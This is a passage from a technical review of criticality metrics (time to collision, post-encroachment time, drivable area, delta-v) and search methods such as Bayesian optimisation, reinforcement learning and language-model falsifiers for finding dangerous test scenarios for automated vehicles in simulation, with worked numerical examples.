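TTC works well for one car following another but often fails at intersections. A program that treats two vehicles as points moving at constant velocity will usually predict no collision, because the points seldom reach the spot where their paths cross at exactly the same instant. TTC is then infinite. Westhofen and colleagues describe how a slight turn by the other vehicle can also make a predicted collision disappear from one time step to the next, so TTC jumps to infinity although the danger has hardly changed. Where TTC is infinite, it gives a search no indication of which changes to the scenario would bring the vehicles closer to a collision.

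Treating each vehicle as a rectangle reduces the problem. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) does this, then divides the shortest distance between the two rectangles along their relative velocity by their relative speed.

*Post-encroachment time* (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Calculating it requires no prediction. If a pedestrian clears the car's path at 4.0 seconds and the car gets there at 5.2, the PET is 1.2 seconds. In run A, where both cars hold the same speed, it equals the headway of 0.3 seconds.

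PET can be computed only after the run, and it is undefined if the second road user never reaches the spot. It also doesn't depend directly on speed, so a bicycle arriving at 3 m/s and a lorry arriving at 25 m/s score the same if they arrive equally long after the first road user has left.

A low PET is a reasonable sign of danger, but a high one is weak evidence of good driving. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) first searched for the timings that gave the lowest PET between simulated pedestrians and a simulated car at a zebra crossing. They then tuned the distance at which the car starts an emergency stop. They did not maximise PET in this step, because a very high value may only mean that the car braked far too early. Instead, they looked for the setting that lost the least time while keeping PET at or above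 1.5 seconds and braking at or below 2.5 m/s².

They tuned the car three times, against different sets of pedestrians, and compared the results on the same 100 combinations of pedestrian and timing.

| Pedestrians used for tuning | Mean PET | Lowest PET | Runs with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Human-like, chosen for low PET | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
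| Human-like, chosen at random | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Rule-based jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The car tuned against the jaywalker ranks first by mean post-encroachment time (PET). But it braked suddenly more than twice as often as the car tuned on low-PET pedestrians and lost five times as much time. The car tuned on random pedestrians also has a high mean PET, but its lowest PET is below the 1.5-second limit. That limit is a convention, and the study covers only one pedestrian and one car at a time.

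### Room to escape

A car 20 metres behind a stopped lorry has the same gap, headway and TTC whether the next lane is empty or full. The driver's options are very different. Althoff and Lutz, in *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles*, measure these options directly through the *drivable area*, the ground, in square metres, that the ego vehicle could still cover at a given time. They define it as

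D(t) = ∪ O(x), over all states x that the car can reach at time t without a collision before the end of the scenario,

where O(x) is the ground the car covers in state x. A path counts only if the car can physically drive it and can stay clear of obstacles to the end, so places from which a crash has become inevitable drop out.

To build a critical scenario, Althoff and Lutz start from an ordinary one and shrink this area. Their program first computes the area at each time step. It then changes one starting value at a time, such as another car's speed or position, and records how much the area grows or shrinks. Let γ be the list of areas over time, B the table of recorded effects, Δx the changes to the starting values and a_ref the target areas. The program chooses the Δx that minimises

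(γ + BΔx − a_ref)ᵀ W (γ + BΔx − a_ref),

where W sets how much each moment counts. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Speeds have to stay between zero and a maximum, and no predicted area may be negative.

The calculation treats the effects as linear and additive, which they aren't, so a step can go too far and leave no drivable area. Such a scenario is useless as a test because every driving system would crash. The algorithm then takes the starting value with the most influence and keeps halving the last change to it until some area returns. If that fails, it moves on to the next value. After that it goes back to the quadratic program, and the search stops when the improvements become small.

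One of the paper's three examples is a rural road where construction blocks the ego vehicle's lane for about 60 metres. A lorry and then a car approach in the other lane. The optimiser raised the ego vehicle's speed from 18 to 27.5 m/s, moved the lorry into the narrow stretch and slowed the car behind it from 28 to 14 m/s. The computation took 35 seconds. The ego vehicle now has to brake hard for the lorry, then speed up and get through before the car arrives. The difficulty of this scenario cannot be judged from any single gap at the start, because it comes from having to do these two things in the right order.

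In another example, the ego vehicle approaches an obstacle that blocks its lane, and the optimiser raises the vehicle's speed from 20 to 44.8 m/s (161 km/h). The vehicle then has almost no way to avoid the obstacle, but the danger comes from its speed, which a driving system would normally choose for itself.

Drivable area doesn't show whether ten square metres is one comfortable gap or two slivers. It also doesn't measure the harm a crash would do or how well the vehicle under test handled the scenario. Klischat, who developed the approach further, counts this last point as an advantage in *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), because the set of possible paths is the same for any planning software and so the scenarios don't depend on one system. That suits a shared benchmark, but it is a drawback when searching for one vehicle's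 worst case, since a software fault may show up in a scenario with plenty of room. Althoff and Lutz also give no guarantee that their program finds the most critical situation, and it changes only how the scenario starts, not how the other vehicles drive afterwards.

### When runs end in a collision

All the metrics so far measure how close a run came to a collision, or how hard it was to avoid one. Once the vehicles touch, the gap and TTC are zero whether the result is a scratched bumper or a death, so ranking collisions requires a measure of harm.

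The simplest is the *impact speed*, the relative speed of the two vehicles at contact, in m/s. Injuries depend more closely on *delta-v*, the change in speed that a vehicle undergoes in the crash. For a car of mass m₁ that runs into the back of one of mass m₂ and stays in contact with it, delta-v is the impact speed times m₂/(m₁ + m₂), which is half the impact speed if the masses are equal. Westhofen and colleagues quote a formula from Joksch for the probability that a collision between two vehicles is fatal:

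P ≈ (delta-v / 31.74 m/s)⁴.

Because of the fourth power, doubling delta-v makes a death sixteen times as likely.

Suppose the ego vehicle's software fails in all three runs and the vehicle never brakes. Run A has no collision because both cars keep the same speed. Run B ends in a crash at an impact speed of 10 m/s, and run C in one at 4 m/s. If the cars have equal mass, the formula gives a fatality risk of about 60 in 100,000 for B and 1.6 in 100,000 for C. Run C was the worst by TTC, but the crash in run B is 39 times as likely to be fatal.

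Now suppose the software works, but the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. The ego vehicle responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². Run A ends at an impact speed of 6.9 m/s and run B at 7.5 m/s, while in run C the ego vehicle stops 1.5 metres short of the car ahead. From most to least severe, the order is B, A, C, the only one of the six possible orders that was missing from the table. Run C, which had the smallest gap and the shortest TTC, is the only run without a crash.

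Impact speed, like the violation scores of Xiao and colleagues, is zero for every near miss and cannot rank them, so a tester can use the margin until a run ends in a collision and the impact speed from then on. Every collision then ranks as worse than every near miss, so a parking bump ranks as worse than missing a pedestrian by centimetres at 30 m/s.

The *conflict index*, one of the metrics in Westhofen and colleagues' review, avoids that hard boundary. It multiplies the estimated energy a collision would have released by e^(−β × PET), which stands for the probability of the collision. β is hard to choose and may depend on the country, the road layout or visibility. For example, an encounter with a PET of 2 seconds has four times the energy of one with a PET of 1 second at half the speed. The faster encounter scores 47% higher than the slower one if β is 1 per second, but 46% lower if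 β is 2 per second.

The review's simple formula for delta-v subtracts one vehicle's speed from the other's and ignores direction, so two equal cars that meet head-on at 15 m/s each would have a delta-v of zero. More elaborate versions account for the angle.

*CCFM* (2026), which presents another scenario generator, reports the share of runs that end in a collision and the average impact speed of those collisions, then combines the two into a single score. The average can mislead in comparisons between generators. If 10 of 100 runs end in collisions at 12 m/s, the average is 12 m/s. If 10 more end in collisions at 4 m/s, the average falls to 8 m/s, although the 10 serious collisions remain. For a worst-case search, the highest impact speed is more useful than the average.

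Metric names can also mislead. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), "time to collision" is the time from the start of the run to the crash. It averages 17.4 seconds for the paper's own scenario generator and 30.3 seconds for a rival, ChatScene. In the usual sense, a time to collision of 17 seconds would be no cause for concern. The paper treats an early crash as a sign of criticality, but a crash after 17 seconds may be no more harmful than one after 30.

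### Choosing a metric

Westhofen and colleagues reviewed 43 metrics and proposed a way to choose among them for a given job. The tester lists the properties that matter, such as the types of road user and scenario the metric has to cover, and turns them into requirements. The tester then ranks the requirements, determines the properties of each metric, and applies the requirements in ranked order, discarding every metric that fails one. If no metric is left, the tester has to relax the requirements or look for more metrics.

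In one example, researchers selected metrics for a test in which an optimiser would search for the most critical starting conditions for an automated car turning left across oncoming traffic. They rejected headway because it is meant for car following, time to collision (TTC) because its simple motion model would rarely predict a collision, and delta-v because it applies only to collisions. They rejected the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) metric because it gives only a yes or no, so an optimiser can't use it to rank scenarios. They also rejected the closest predicted distance because it doesn't sufficiently account for the turning car's speed. Fourteen metrics remained, including post-encroachment time (PET), required acceleration and several estimates of collision probability.

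The researchers conclude that a tester should combine several metrics chosen for the job. That seems right, since the metrics give such different results for even three simple runs. The individual ratings are less well supported, because for many of the metrics the researchers found no published evidence about validity or reliability and relied on their own judgement. They call for quantitative studies to check it.

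The metrics agree more on recorded traffic than in the three invented runs. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared how metrics rank objects in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Every pair of established metrics, including TTC, headway and required deceleration, had a rank correlation above 0.69 in magnitude, where 1 would mean identical or exactly reversed rankings. The paper concludes that any one of them makes the others largely redundant. A new metric based on the effort needed to steer clear had correlations below 0.15 with the established metrics that describe motion along the road, so it added information they lacked.

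If two metrics with a correlation of 0.69 follow a joint normal distribution, they rank about one pair of encounters in four in opposite orders. Metrics can also agree about the harmless encounters that make up most recorded traffic while disagreeing about the worst ones. A search program looks for extreme values of whichever metric it uses, so it is likely to find scenarios on which the metrics differ.

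### Do near misses predict crashes?

A severity metric is useful for judging safety only if bad values correlate with real crashes. One way to check is to compare the metric with crash records across many places. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) counted hard braking by cars connected to Google's Android Auto on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. They compared the rates with ten years of police-reported crashes, allowing for road type, ramps, lanes and bends.

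Road segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states. The association was statistically significant, but much stronger in Virginia than in California. The model uses the logarithm of the braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If this is the natural logarithm, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia and only 1.4% more in California. The braking data come from September 2025 and the crashes from the years before, so the comparison can reflect only lasting features of a road. One place with such features is a motorway junction in the San Francisco Bay Area that had more than 80 crashes in ten years, where hard braking was over 70 times as frequent as on the average Californian freeway.

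Smaller studies have found similar results. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a strong rank correlation between hard braking and 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight intersections with traffic lights. Eight sites is a small sample, however, and all of this evidence is about places. It supports using near misses to find dangerous junctions, but it doesn't show that, of two individual runs, the run that scores worse was closer to a crash. A search relies on that assumption.

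Counting near misses below a threshold also doesn't give the probability of a crash, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. *Extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics for rare events, offers a way to estimate it. The analyst collects encounters with a TTC below some threshold h, fits a curve to how often the lower values occur, and extends the curve to zero, where the vehicles touch. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the probability that such an encounter is a crash is

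R = (1 + ξh/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes the spread of the values and ξ the shape of the tail. The answer can be very sensitive to the shape. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and σ at 0.5, a ξ of −0.2 gives one crash in about 98 encounters, and a ξ of −0.3 gives one in about 2,150.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that Åsljung and colleagues applied the theory to car-following metrics, using real data from ordinary driving. Their collision estimates were consistent with traffic statistics and required far less driving than a conventional statistical test.

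Liu and colleagues tested whether simulated near misses can also predict crashes. They ran five one-hour simulations of each of five Leeds intersections with traffic lights, and compared the predicted crashes with police reports from 2021 to 2023. One driver model was a standard set of rules with default settings, and the other was a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Near misses from the learned model gave predictions in line with the real crash figures. Those from the rule-based model gave no meaningful prediction, even with the same metric and intersections. A severity metric therefore can't make up for unrealistic driver behaviour in the simulation.

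"In line with" is a fairly lenient standard here, because crashes at any one intersection are rare. Under Liu and colleagues' uncertainty formula, an intersection with three crashes in three years could have a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year. They also counted the crashes that the learned model itself produced, but these predicted the real figures poorly. They conclude that the model's near misses were realistic but its crashes were not.

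The extrapolation also assumes that the encounters are independent samples from the same traffic. Runs from a worst-case search don't meet that condition because the program picks each one for its danger, so a tester can't estimate a crash rate by fitting a curve to them.

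## How does the search find a bad scenario?

Every search method proposes a scenario, simulates it and computes its margin, then repeats until it reaches its limit on simulation runs. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the next scenario and how much access to the simulator and the driving system that choice requires.

### One round of the loop

The program first has to describe a scenario as a list of numbers. *Learning Critical Scenarios in Feedback Control Systems for Automated Driving* (Zhu, Bemporad and colleagues, 2022) separates the parameters that stay fixed from those the search may change. In one test case, on a one-way road with two lanes, the lane width, vehicle size and starting lane of each car are fixed, and the search chooses only the starting position and speed of each other car. With three other cars, that makes six numbers. If the other cars could also change speed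 during the run, each would need several more.

The simulator then runs the scenario, and the program computes a margin or another score from the recording. Zhu and colleagues look for collisions. If a run has none, their score adds up the distances between the ego vehicle and the other cars at every time step, so closer runs score lower. If the ego vehicle hits one car, every car it missed adds the same fixed amount. They chose this because the exact distance to an avoided car is a poor measure of danger, and rewarding closeness could lead the search to scenarios where cars merely drive side by side.

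Zhu and colleagues end the search after a number of runs that they set in advance.

### Why a search can get stuck

Consider again the car that cuts in at 12 m/s in front of an ego vehicle doing 20 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and a required gap of 2 metres. Suppose the ego vehicle's software now chooses between two braking levels when it detects the cut-in. It brakes gently, at 3.2 m/s², if the starting gap d is 14 metres or more, and at 6 m/s² if the gap is shorter. The gap shrinks by 4 metres during the reaction time, and then by 10 metres under gentle braking or 5.33 metres under hard braking. The margin in metres is therefore

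m(d) = d − 16 if d ≥ 14, and m(d) = d − 11.33 if d < 14.

The search can try gaps from 12 to 40 metres. As the gap shortens from 40 metres, the margin falls steadily to −2 at 14 metres, where the bumpers touch. Just below 14 metres, the hard braking takes over and the margin jumps to almost 2.67. It then falls to 0.67 at 12 metres.

The 12-metre scenario is a *local minimum*, meaning that its margin is lower than at any nearby gap but not the lowest overall. A search that starts at 13 metres and accepts only improvements will stop at 12 and wrongly report that the vehicle always keeps its distance. The same search will find the collision at 14 metres if it starts at 20 and takes small enough steps.

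Real controllers have switches like this one. In *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested two standard car-following formulas. One, Wiedemann 99, has separate rules for free driving, approaching, following and emergencies. In some scenarios it kept using the approaching or following rule until both the gap and the speed difference had passed a threshold, so it reacted late. The other, the Intelligent Driver Model, adjusts continuously to the gap and handled more of the scenarios.

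The search is also harder because taking a minimum creates kinks and flat stretches, and because some constraints apply to things that change in whole steps, such as the selected gear. With many parameters, there can be many local minima, so Corso and colleagues recommend methods that can escape them.

### Simulated annealing and genetic algorithms

*Simulated annealing* starts from one scenario and takes random steps. It always accepts a step that lowers the margin, and it accepts a step that raises the margin by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), where β grows during the search. In the cut-in, a step from 12 to 13.5 metres raises the margin by 1.5, so the program accepts it with probability 22% when β is 1 and about 0.06% when β is 5. Early in the search, the program can therefore climb out of the local minimum at 12 metres and reach the failures beyond 14. Later it settles into the lowest region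 it has found.

A random step can also land outside the permitted ranges. Corso and colleagues describe how Abbas and colleagues avoid this. Their search picks a random direction, calculates how far the scenario can move in that direction before it breaks a limit, and draws the step length from that range. A parameter close to its limit can then restrict how far all the others move, so Aerts and colleagues later drew a separate length for each parameter. They also let the search choose how finely to divide time, because some failures require inputs that change faster than a coarse division allows.

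A *genetic algorithm* works on a whole population of scenarios. In each round it:

1. simulates every scenario in the population;
2. selects parents, favouring those with low margins;
3. combines pairs of parents into new scenarios, either by taking some values from each or by averaging them;
4. changes a few values at random.

The combining step can join two conditions that are harmless separately. In the first cut-in example, where the margin was d − 0.5v − v²/8 − 2, a gap of 13 metres with a closing speed of 3 m/s leaves a margin of 8.4, and a gap of 28 metres with a closing speed of 8 m/s leaves 14. Combining the 13-metre gap with the 8 m/s closing speed gives a margin of −1. Averaging the same two parents gives a margin of 12, so the result depends on how the step combines them.

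Corso and Kochenderfer used a genetic algorithm to evolve descriptions of failures instead of single scenarios. Each candidate is a short temporal-logic formula about what the other road users do, and its score is the average cost of scenarios that fit it. An engineer can see from a good formula what a group of failures has in common. However, generating scenarios that fit a given formula is hard in general.

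Both methods need only a score for each run of the driving system, so a tester can use them without seeing its code. They can need a great many runs because they don't model how the margin depends on the scenario. Genetic algorithms also aren't guaranteed to find the worst case, although they have worked on problems with very large input spaces, such as collision avoidance between several aircraft.

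### Bayesian optimisation

If each simulation takes minutes, using some computation to choose the next one is worthwhile. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a *surrogate model* to the runs so far. For every scenario, the surrogate predicts the margin and gives a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty. An *acquisition function* combines the two into a single score. The program simulates the scenario with the best score, adds the result to its data and refits the surrogate.

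For one parameter, there is a surrogate simple enough to work out by hand, the Wiener process. Between two neighbouring runs at gaps a and b, its prediction is the straight line joining their margins, and its standard deviation is

s √((d − a)(b − d) / (b − a)).

The uncertainty is zero at the runs and largest halfway between them. The constant s, set to 3 here, represents how rough the tester expects the margin to be. The acquisition function is the prediction minus two standard deviations, an optimistic estimate of how low the margin might go. The program considers 57 gaps, from 12 to 40 metres in half-metre steps, and is given no information about the two braking levels.

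The search begins with runs at gaps of 12, 26 and 40 metres, which give margins of 0.67, 10 and 24. For a gap of 16.5 metres, the straight line between the first two runs gives a predicted margin of 3.67, and the standard deviation is 3√(4.5 × 9.5 / 14) = 5.24. The acquisition value is the predicted margin minus two standard deviations, 3.67 − 10.48 = −6.82. This is the lowest value of all the candidates, so the search simulates this scenario next.

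| Round | Gap chosen | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Acquisition value | Simulated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 m | 3.67 | 5.24 | −6.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 14.5 m | 0.57 | 3.16 | −5.75 | −1.50 |
| 3 | 13.5 m | −0.63 | 2.32 | −5.28 | 2.17 |

Round 1 produces a near miss. The runs at gaps of 12 and 16.5 metres now both have low margins, and no run has tested a gap between them, so the search tries one in round 2 and finds a failure. A falsification search would stop after this fifth run. In round 3, the search tries a slightly shorter gap to find a worse failure, but the ego vehicle brakes hard and the margin rises.

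In round 4 the lowest acquisition value is at 19 metres, where the prediction is 3 and the nearest runs are far apart. The run passes, but the method needs runs like this to find failures far from the ones it already has. A program that always simulated the lowest prediction could easily miss those failures.

The search reaches the true worst case, at 14 metres, only in round 9. After round 3, the surrogate predicts a margin of 0.33 there because it draws a straight line between the runs at 13.5 and 14.5 metres, which can't represent a jump. Surrogates used in practice are usually smoother, so sudden changes in the vehicle's behaviour are even harder for them to represent.

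Zhu and colleagues use a closely related method. Their surrogate is a smooth curve through all the earlier scores, and in place of a standard deviation they add a term that favours scenarios far from earlier runs. The first runs cover the whole scenario space. After that, a standard optimiser finds the scenario with the best combined value, which is quick because it needs no simulation. A weight on the distance term lets the tester choose between concentrated and varied results.

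Like annealing, Bayesian optimisation needs only the score, and it can also handle a simulator whose results vary slightly when a scenario is repeated. Its main weakness is that Gaussian processes, the usual surrogates, become impractical with many parameters or many runs. Corso and colleagues describe two ways around this. One fits a coarse surrogate to the whole space and finer ones to promising regions, and the other searches a random projection of the parameters with fewer dimensions.

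### Road users that choose their actions step by step

In the searches described so far, the program fixes the whole scenario before the run starts. This makes it hard to find a driver who cuts in and then brakes at the worst moment, because that moment depends on what the ego vehicle does.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a *policy*, a rule that gives the other road user's next action for each traffic situation. At each step of a run:

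1. the policy receives the current state, such as the positions and speeds of the vehicles;
2. it outputs an action, such as braking or steering;
3. the simulator moves everything forward by one step;
4. the program computes a reward, which is higher when the margin is lower.

After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high total reward become more likely. In the cut-in, training could produce a policy that brakes the other car just after the ego vehicle starts braking gently. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95 per half-second step, a crash after five seconds adds about 60% as much to the total reward as an immediate one.

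*Monte Carlo tree search* also works step by step, but it builds a tree of the action sequences tried so far. Each pass follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new action, completes the run with a simple default rule, and uses the result to update the value of every action along the way. The next pass favours branches that led to low margins.

Besides a score, these methods usually need the state of the traffic at every step, and they must be able to choose an action before the run continues. Most reinforcement learning works with a simulator that can only reset and move forward. The tester still doesn't need the driving system's code. A trained policy also avoids much of the growth in possible action sequences, because it stores a rule for choosing actions instead of a list of them.

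Training a reinforcement learning policy can take many runs and sometimes fails for reasons that are hard to trace. If the policy is rewarded only for crashes, it may learn to ram the ego vehicle. Adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning method, counters this by also rewarding likely actions.

Another approach saves simulation runs by reusing parts of earlier ones. A *rapidly exploring random tree* picks a random traffic state, finds the most similar state it has already reached, and simulates an action that leads from there towards the target. Koschi and colleagues reversed the procedure for adaptive cruise control, working backwards from a collision to find how it could have happened. According to Corso and colleagues, this was better at finding rare failures but took more computation. It also requires a simulator that can start from any state, and many can't.

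### Gradients through a traffic model

All these methods learn from finished runs or from individual steps. A tester who has equations for how the traffic moves can use calculus to compute directly how each action affects the margin.

If a car ahead brakes 1 m/s² harder for the first half-second of a three-second run, and the ego vehicle's movement stays the same, the gap at the end is 1.375 metres shorter. If the extra braking comes in the last half-second, the gap is only 0.125 metres shorter. These two numbers are part of the *gradient*, the list of effects that a small change in each action would have. The program changes every action a little in the direction that lowers the margin, simulates again and recomputes the gradient. One pass through the equations gives all the effects, however many actions there are, whereas a tester without the equations would have to vary each action separately.

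KING, a method that Hanselmann and colleagues published in 2022, uses a bicycle model for this, which treats each car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use for their own simulated car, the position (x, y) of the front wheel and the heading θ change at the rates

ẋ = v cos(θ + ψ), ẏ = v sin(θ + ψ), θ̇ = v sin(ψ) / L,

where v is the speed, ψ the steering angle and L the length of the car. Every operation has a derivative, so the program can trace a change in the final gap back to the steering and speed at each earlier moment. Hanselmann and colleagues found that gradients through the motion of the vehicles were enough to guide the search. The driving system therefore doesn't have to be differentiable, but the tester needs a motion model that matches the simulator reasonably well.

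The bicycle model allows any movement a car can physically make, including ones a driver would be unlikely to choose. STRIVE, from Rempe and colleagues in the same year, uses a traffic model learned from recorded driving. The model represents each road user's movement as a short list of numbers, which a decoder turns into a path. STRIVE changes these numbers instead of the path itself, so the result stays close to the kind of driving in the recordings. It may therefore be unable to find manoeuvres that are absent from the recordings.

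*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two optimisations that STRIVE runs. The first moves the traffic to cause a failure of a given planner, the part of the driving system that chooses the path. The second looks for a path on which the ego vehicle would have been safe, and STRIVE keeps the scenario only if this search succeeds. But because the second optimisation works on the whole run at once, the safe path can begin to avoid a danger before a driver could have seen it.

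Gradient methods also get stuck in local minima. In the cut-in with two braking levels, the margin falls by a metre for every metre taken off the gap, on both sides of the jump. A search starting at 13 metres moves to 12, away from the failure, because the gradient doesn't reflect the change in the ego vehicle's behaviour at 14. The usual remedy is to start from many different scenarios.

### Searching for the boundary

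The search can also locate the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios, where the margin is zero. A manufacturer can use this boundary to set the limits of the operational design domain, which a single worst case isn't enough to do. In the cut-in, once the search has a failure at 14.5 metres and a pass at 16.5, it can test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat until it has located the boundary at 16 metres. With two or more parameters, the boundary is a curve or a surface, and the search has to trace all of it.

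Wang and colleagues did this for three vehicles driving one behind another. The first brakes suddenly, the ego vehicle is in the middle, and a human-driven car follows. The Intelligent Driver Model controls the ego vehicle. The parameters are how hard the first vehicle brakes, the gap between it and the ego vehicle, and the speed all three share at the start. With 40 values for each, there are 64,000 scenarios. The score is the lowest time to collision (TTC) during the run.

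The researchers divided the scenario space into 64 blocks of 1,000 scenarios and simulated 640 scenarios, spread evenly over the blocks. They used the results to train a small neural network as the surrogate model. To decide where to simulate next, they gave each block the weight

w = 0.5ε + 0.5R,

where ε is the surrogate's error in that block and R is the difference between the highest and lowest TTC there. The first term sends runs to places where the surrogate is poor, and the second to places where safety changes quickly, which is where a boundary is likely to be. They repeated this with 640 new runs at a time. The error fell quickly until the fourth round and hardly changed in the next four, so they kept the surrogate from round four, which had used 2,560 runs, or 4% of the scenarios.

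They then searched the surrogate, which requires no further simulation. From 640 random starting points, the program followed the gradient towards lower TTC and recorded where each path crossed from no collision to collision. They fitted a smooth surface through these crossing points, which gives a critical speed for each combination of braking and gap. When they checked the surface against simulations of all 64,000 scenarios, it correctly classified 97.42% of the collisions and misclassified 0.29% of the safe scenarios as collisions.

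This is a good result for 4% of the runs, but only the full set of simulations showed that 4% was enough, and a tester with a real driving system couldn't run the full set. The vehicle under test was also a short formula that responds smoothly, and the problem had only three parameters. A surface with one critical speed for each braking level and gap cannot describe an isolated pocket of failures, like the one between 14 and 16 metres in the cut-in. The score also includes the TTC between the ego vehicle and the car behind, so in some of the collisions the human-driven car may have run into the ego vehicle.

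Wang and colleagues add a safety zone next to the boundary. They take one step towards safety from each boundary scenario, with a longer step where TTC changes faster. This makes the zone wider where a small change in speed or distance could turn a safe scenario into a crash. They suggest that a vehicle entering the zone could warn its occupants or adjust its path.

### Language models that propose inputs

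None of the numerical methods uses the meaning of the parameters. Bayesian optimisation, for example, treats a throttle setting as just a number between 0 and 100. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) replaces the optimiser with a language model. The prompt contains the signal temporal logic (STL) formula to violate, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten runs. For each run, it lists the inputs, the robustness, some of the output values, and the moment that determined the robustness. The model replies with one new set of inputs, and the simulator runs it. The loop ends when the robustness is negative or after 100 runs.

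In the automatic-transmission benchmark, the car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The input is seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 seconds. The car reaches 119.6 with full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, and 120.2 with full throttle throughout. In all ten repetitions, the language model's first attempt was full throttle with no braking.

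The researchers tested 21 specifications from a yearly competition for falsification tools. They ranked the tools by how many of ten repetitions found a failure, then by the average number of runs. Their method came first on 14 specifications, including two ties. It found a failure in the first simulation every time on six specifications. It never found one on four others, although at least one rival tool did in every repetition. Two of those four involve gear changes, where the robustness stays at fixed levels and gives the model no information about whether a change helped. The rivals were allowed up to 1,500 runs, so the method might have done better on the hard specifications with more runs.

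When the prompt included the names of the inputs and the formula, a smaller language model found a speed-limit violation in every repetition, after 1.4 runs on average. When the prompt listed the inputs only by number and gave only the robustness, the model needed an average of 25.2 runs and found no violation in one repetition out of ten. But on one of the neural-network benchmarks, it found a failure in the first run even without the names, so the names can't explain every success. The language models may also have been trained on the benchmarks, which have been public for years.

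The method needs only the simulator's outputs and meaningful signal names. Fewer runs don't necessarily take less time, because the model used in the main comparison took an average of 82 seconds per round on the transmission benchmarks. None of the benchmarks is a complete automated-driving system, where the worst input is rarely as obvious as pressing the accelerator.

### Scenarios solved from a written specification

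Zeng and colleagues use the language model earlier in the process. It turns a description such as "the car ahead brakes hard" into an STL specification. A gradient method then starts from an ordinary scene and makes the smallest change that satisfies the specification.

The central problem is that an attack and a safe response pull in opposite directions. If a single objective asks the other car to cut in dangerously and the ego vehicle to stay safe, the cheapest solution may be to move the other car away again. In this method, each clause of the specification therefore has an *owner*, the one road user whose movement it may change. The steps are:

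1. A language model drafts the specification, and a program checks it and returns any errors for up to three rounds of repair.
2. The solver changes the attacking car's movement while the ego vehicle keeps its original path, as if it had not noticed.
3. The program finds the moment when the attack becomes observable.
4. With the attack fixed, the solver changes the ego vehicle's path, but only from 0.6 seconds after that moment.
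5. The program accepts the scenario if every clause holds.

The hard-braking specification requires the car ahead to brake at more than 3.5 m/s² for one second and the ego vehicle's original path to end in a collision with that car.

The researchers tested the method on 400 cases of cut-ins and braking, using specifications they wrote themselves. Separate checks counted a scenario as valid if the attack was dangerous, the ego vehicle could avoid it, and the cars stayed on the road, among other conditions. The method produced valid scenarios in 71% of cases, compared with 57% for a weighted sum tuned for each scenario type. When they let each clause move both vehicles, the rate dropped to 1%. The program's own acceptance test passed 204 scenarios, of which 203 were valid, but it also rejected 81 valid ones.

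The results were much weaker when language models wrote the specifications. Six models produced 152 valid scenarios in 698 attempts. When the same models wrote program code for the objective instead, they produced 100. In the comparison the researchers had planned beforehand, however, the advantage of specifications over code was 4 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 14, so it could be due to chance. A common fault was a specification that nothing could satisfy, such as one that required a crossing car to stay within the ego vehicle's road. With several descriptions and drafts per type, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation defined by the US road safety agency, NHTSA. For four of those 11, it produced only one.

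Two learned planners failed on the generated scenarios 5 to 15 percentage points more often than on the original scenes. However, the solver stops at the mildest attack that meets the specification. Half of the valid braking scenarios from the public nuScenes data required the ego vehicle to brake only very gently, at no more than 0.5 m/s². The researchers added a clause requiring that the ego vehicle would need to brake at more than 4 m/s² to stop behind the other car. This raised the median required braking to 2.0 m/s² and reduced the number of valid scenarios from 73 to 64 out of 100. On those 64 cases, one planner's failure rate rose from 13% to 42%.

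The solver needs no access to the driving system under test, because it works only with the paths in the starting scene. The same scenarios can therefore test many systems. But the tested vehicle's behaviour doesn't affect which scenario the solver chooses, so if the vehicle's software has a weakness like the one at 14 metres in the cut-in, the solver will find it only by chance.

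## What has the search found, and does it beat random testing?

The simplest way to test a driving system in simulation is to draw scenarios at random from the permitted ranges and ignore the margins. If a share p of all scenarios fail, random sampling needs 1/p runs on average to find the first failure. The chance of finding at least one in N runs is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When 6% of scenarios fail, random testing finds a failure in about 17 runs on average, so a guided search can't save much. When one in 10,000 fails, 1,500 random runs have only a 14% chance of finding a failure. A guided search is worth the extra effort only if it finds failures in fewer runs than random testing would.

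### Crashes in Baidu Apollo

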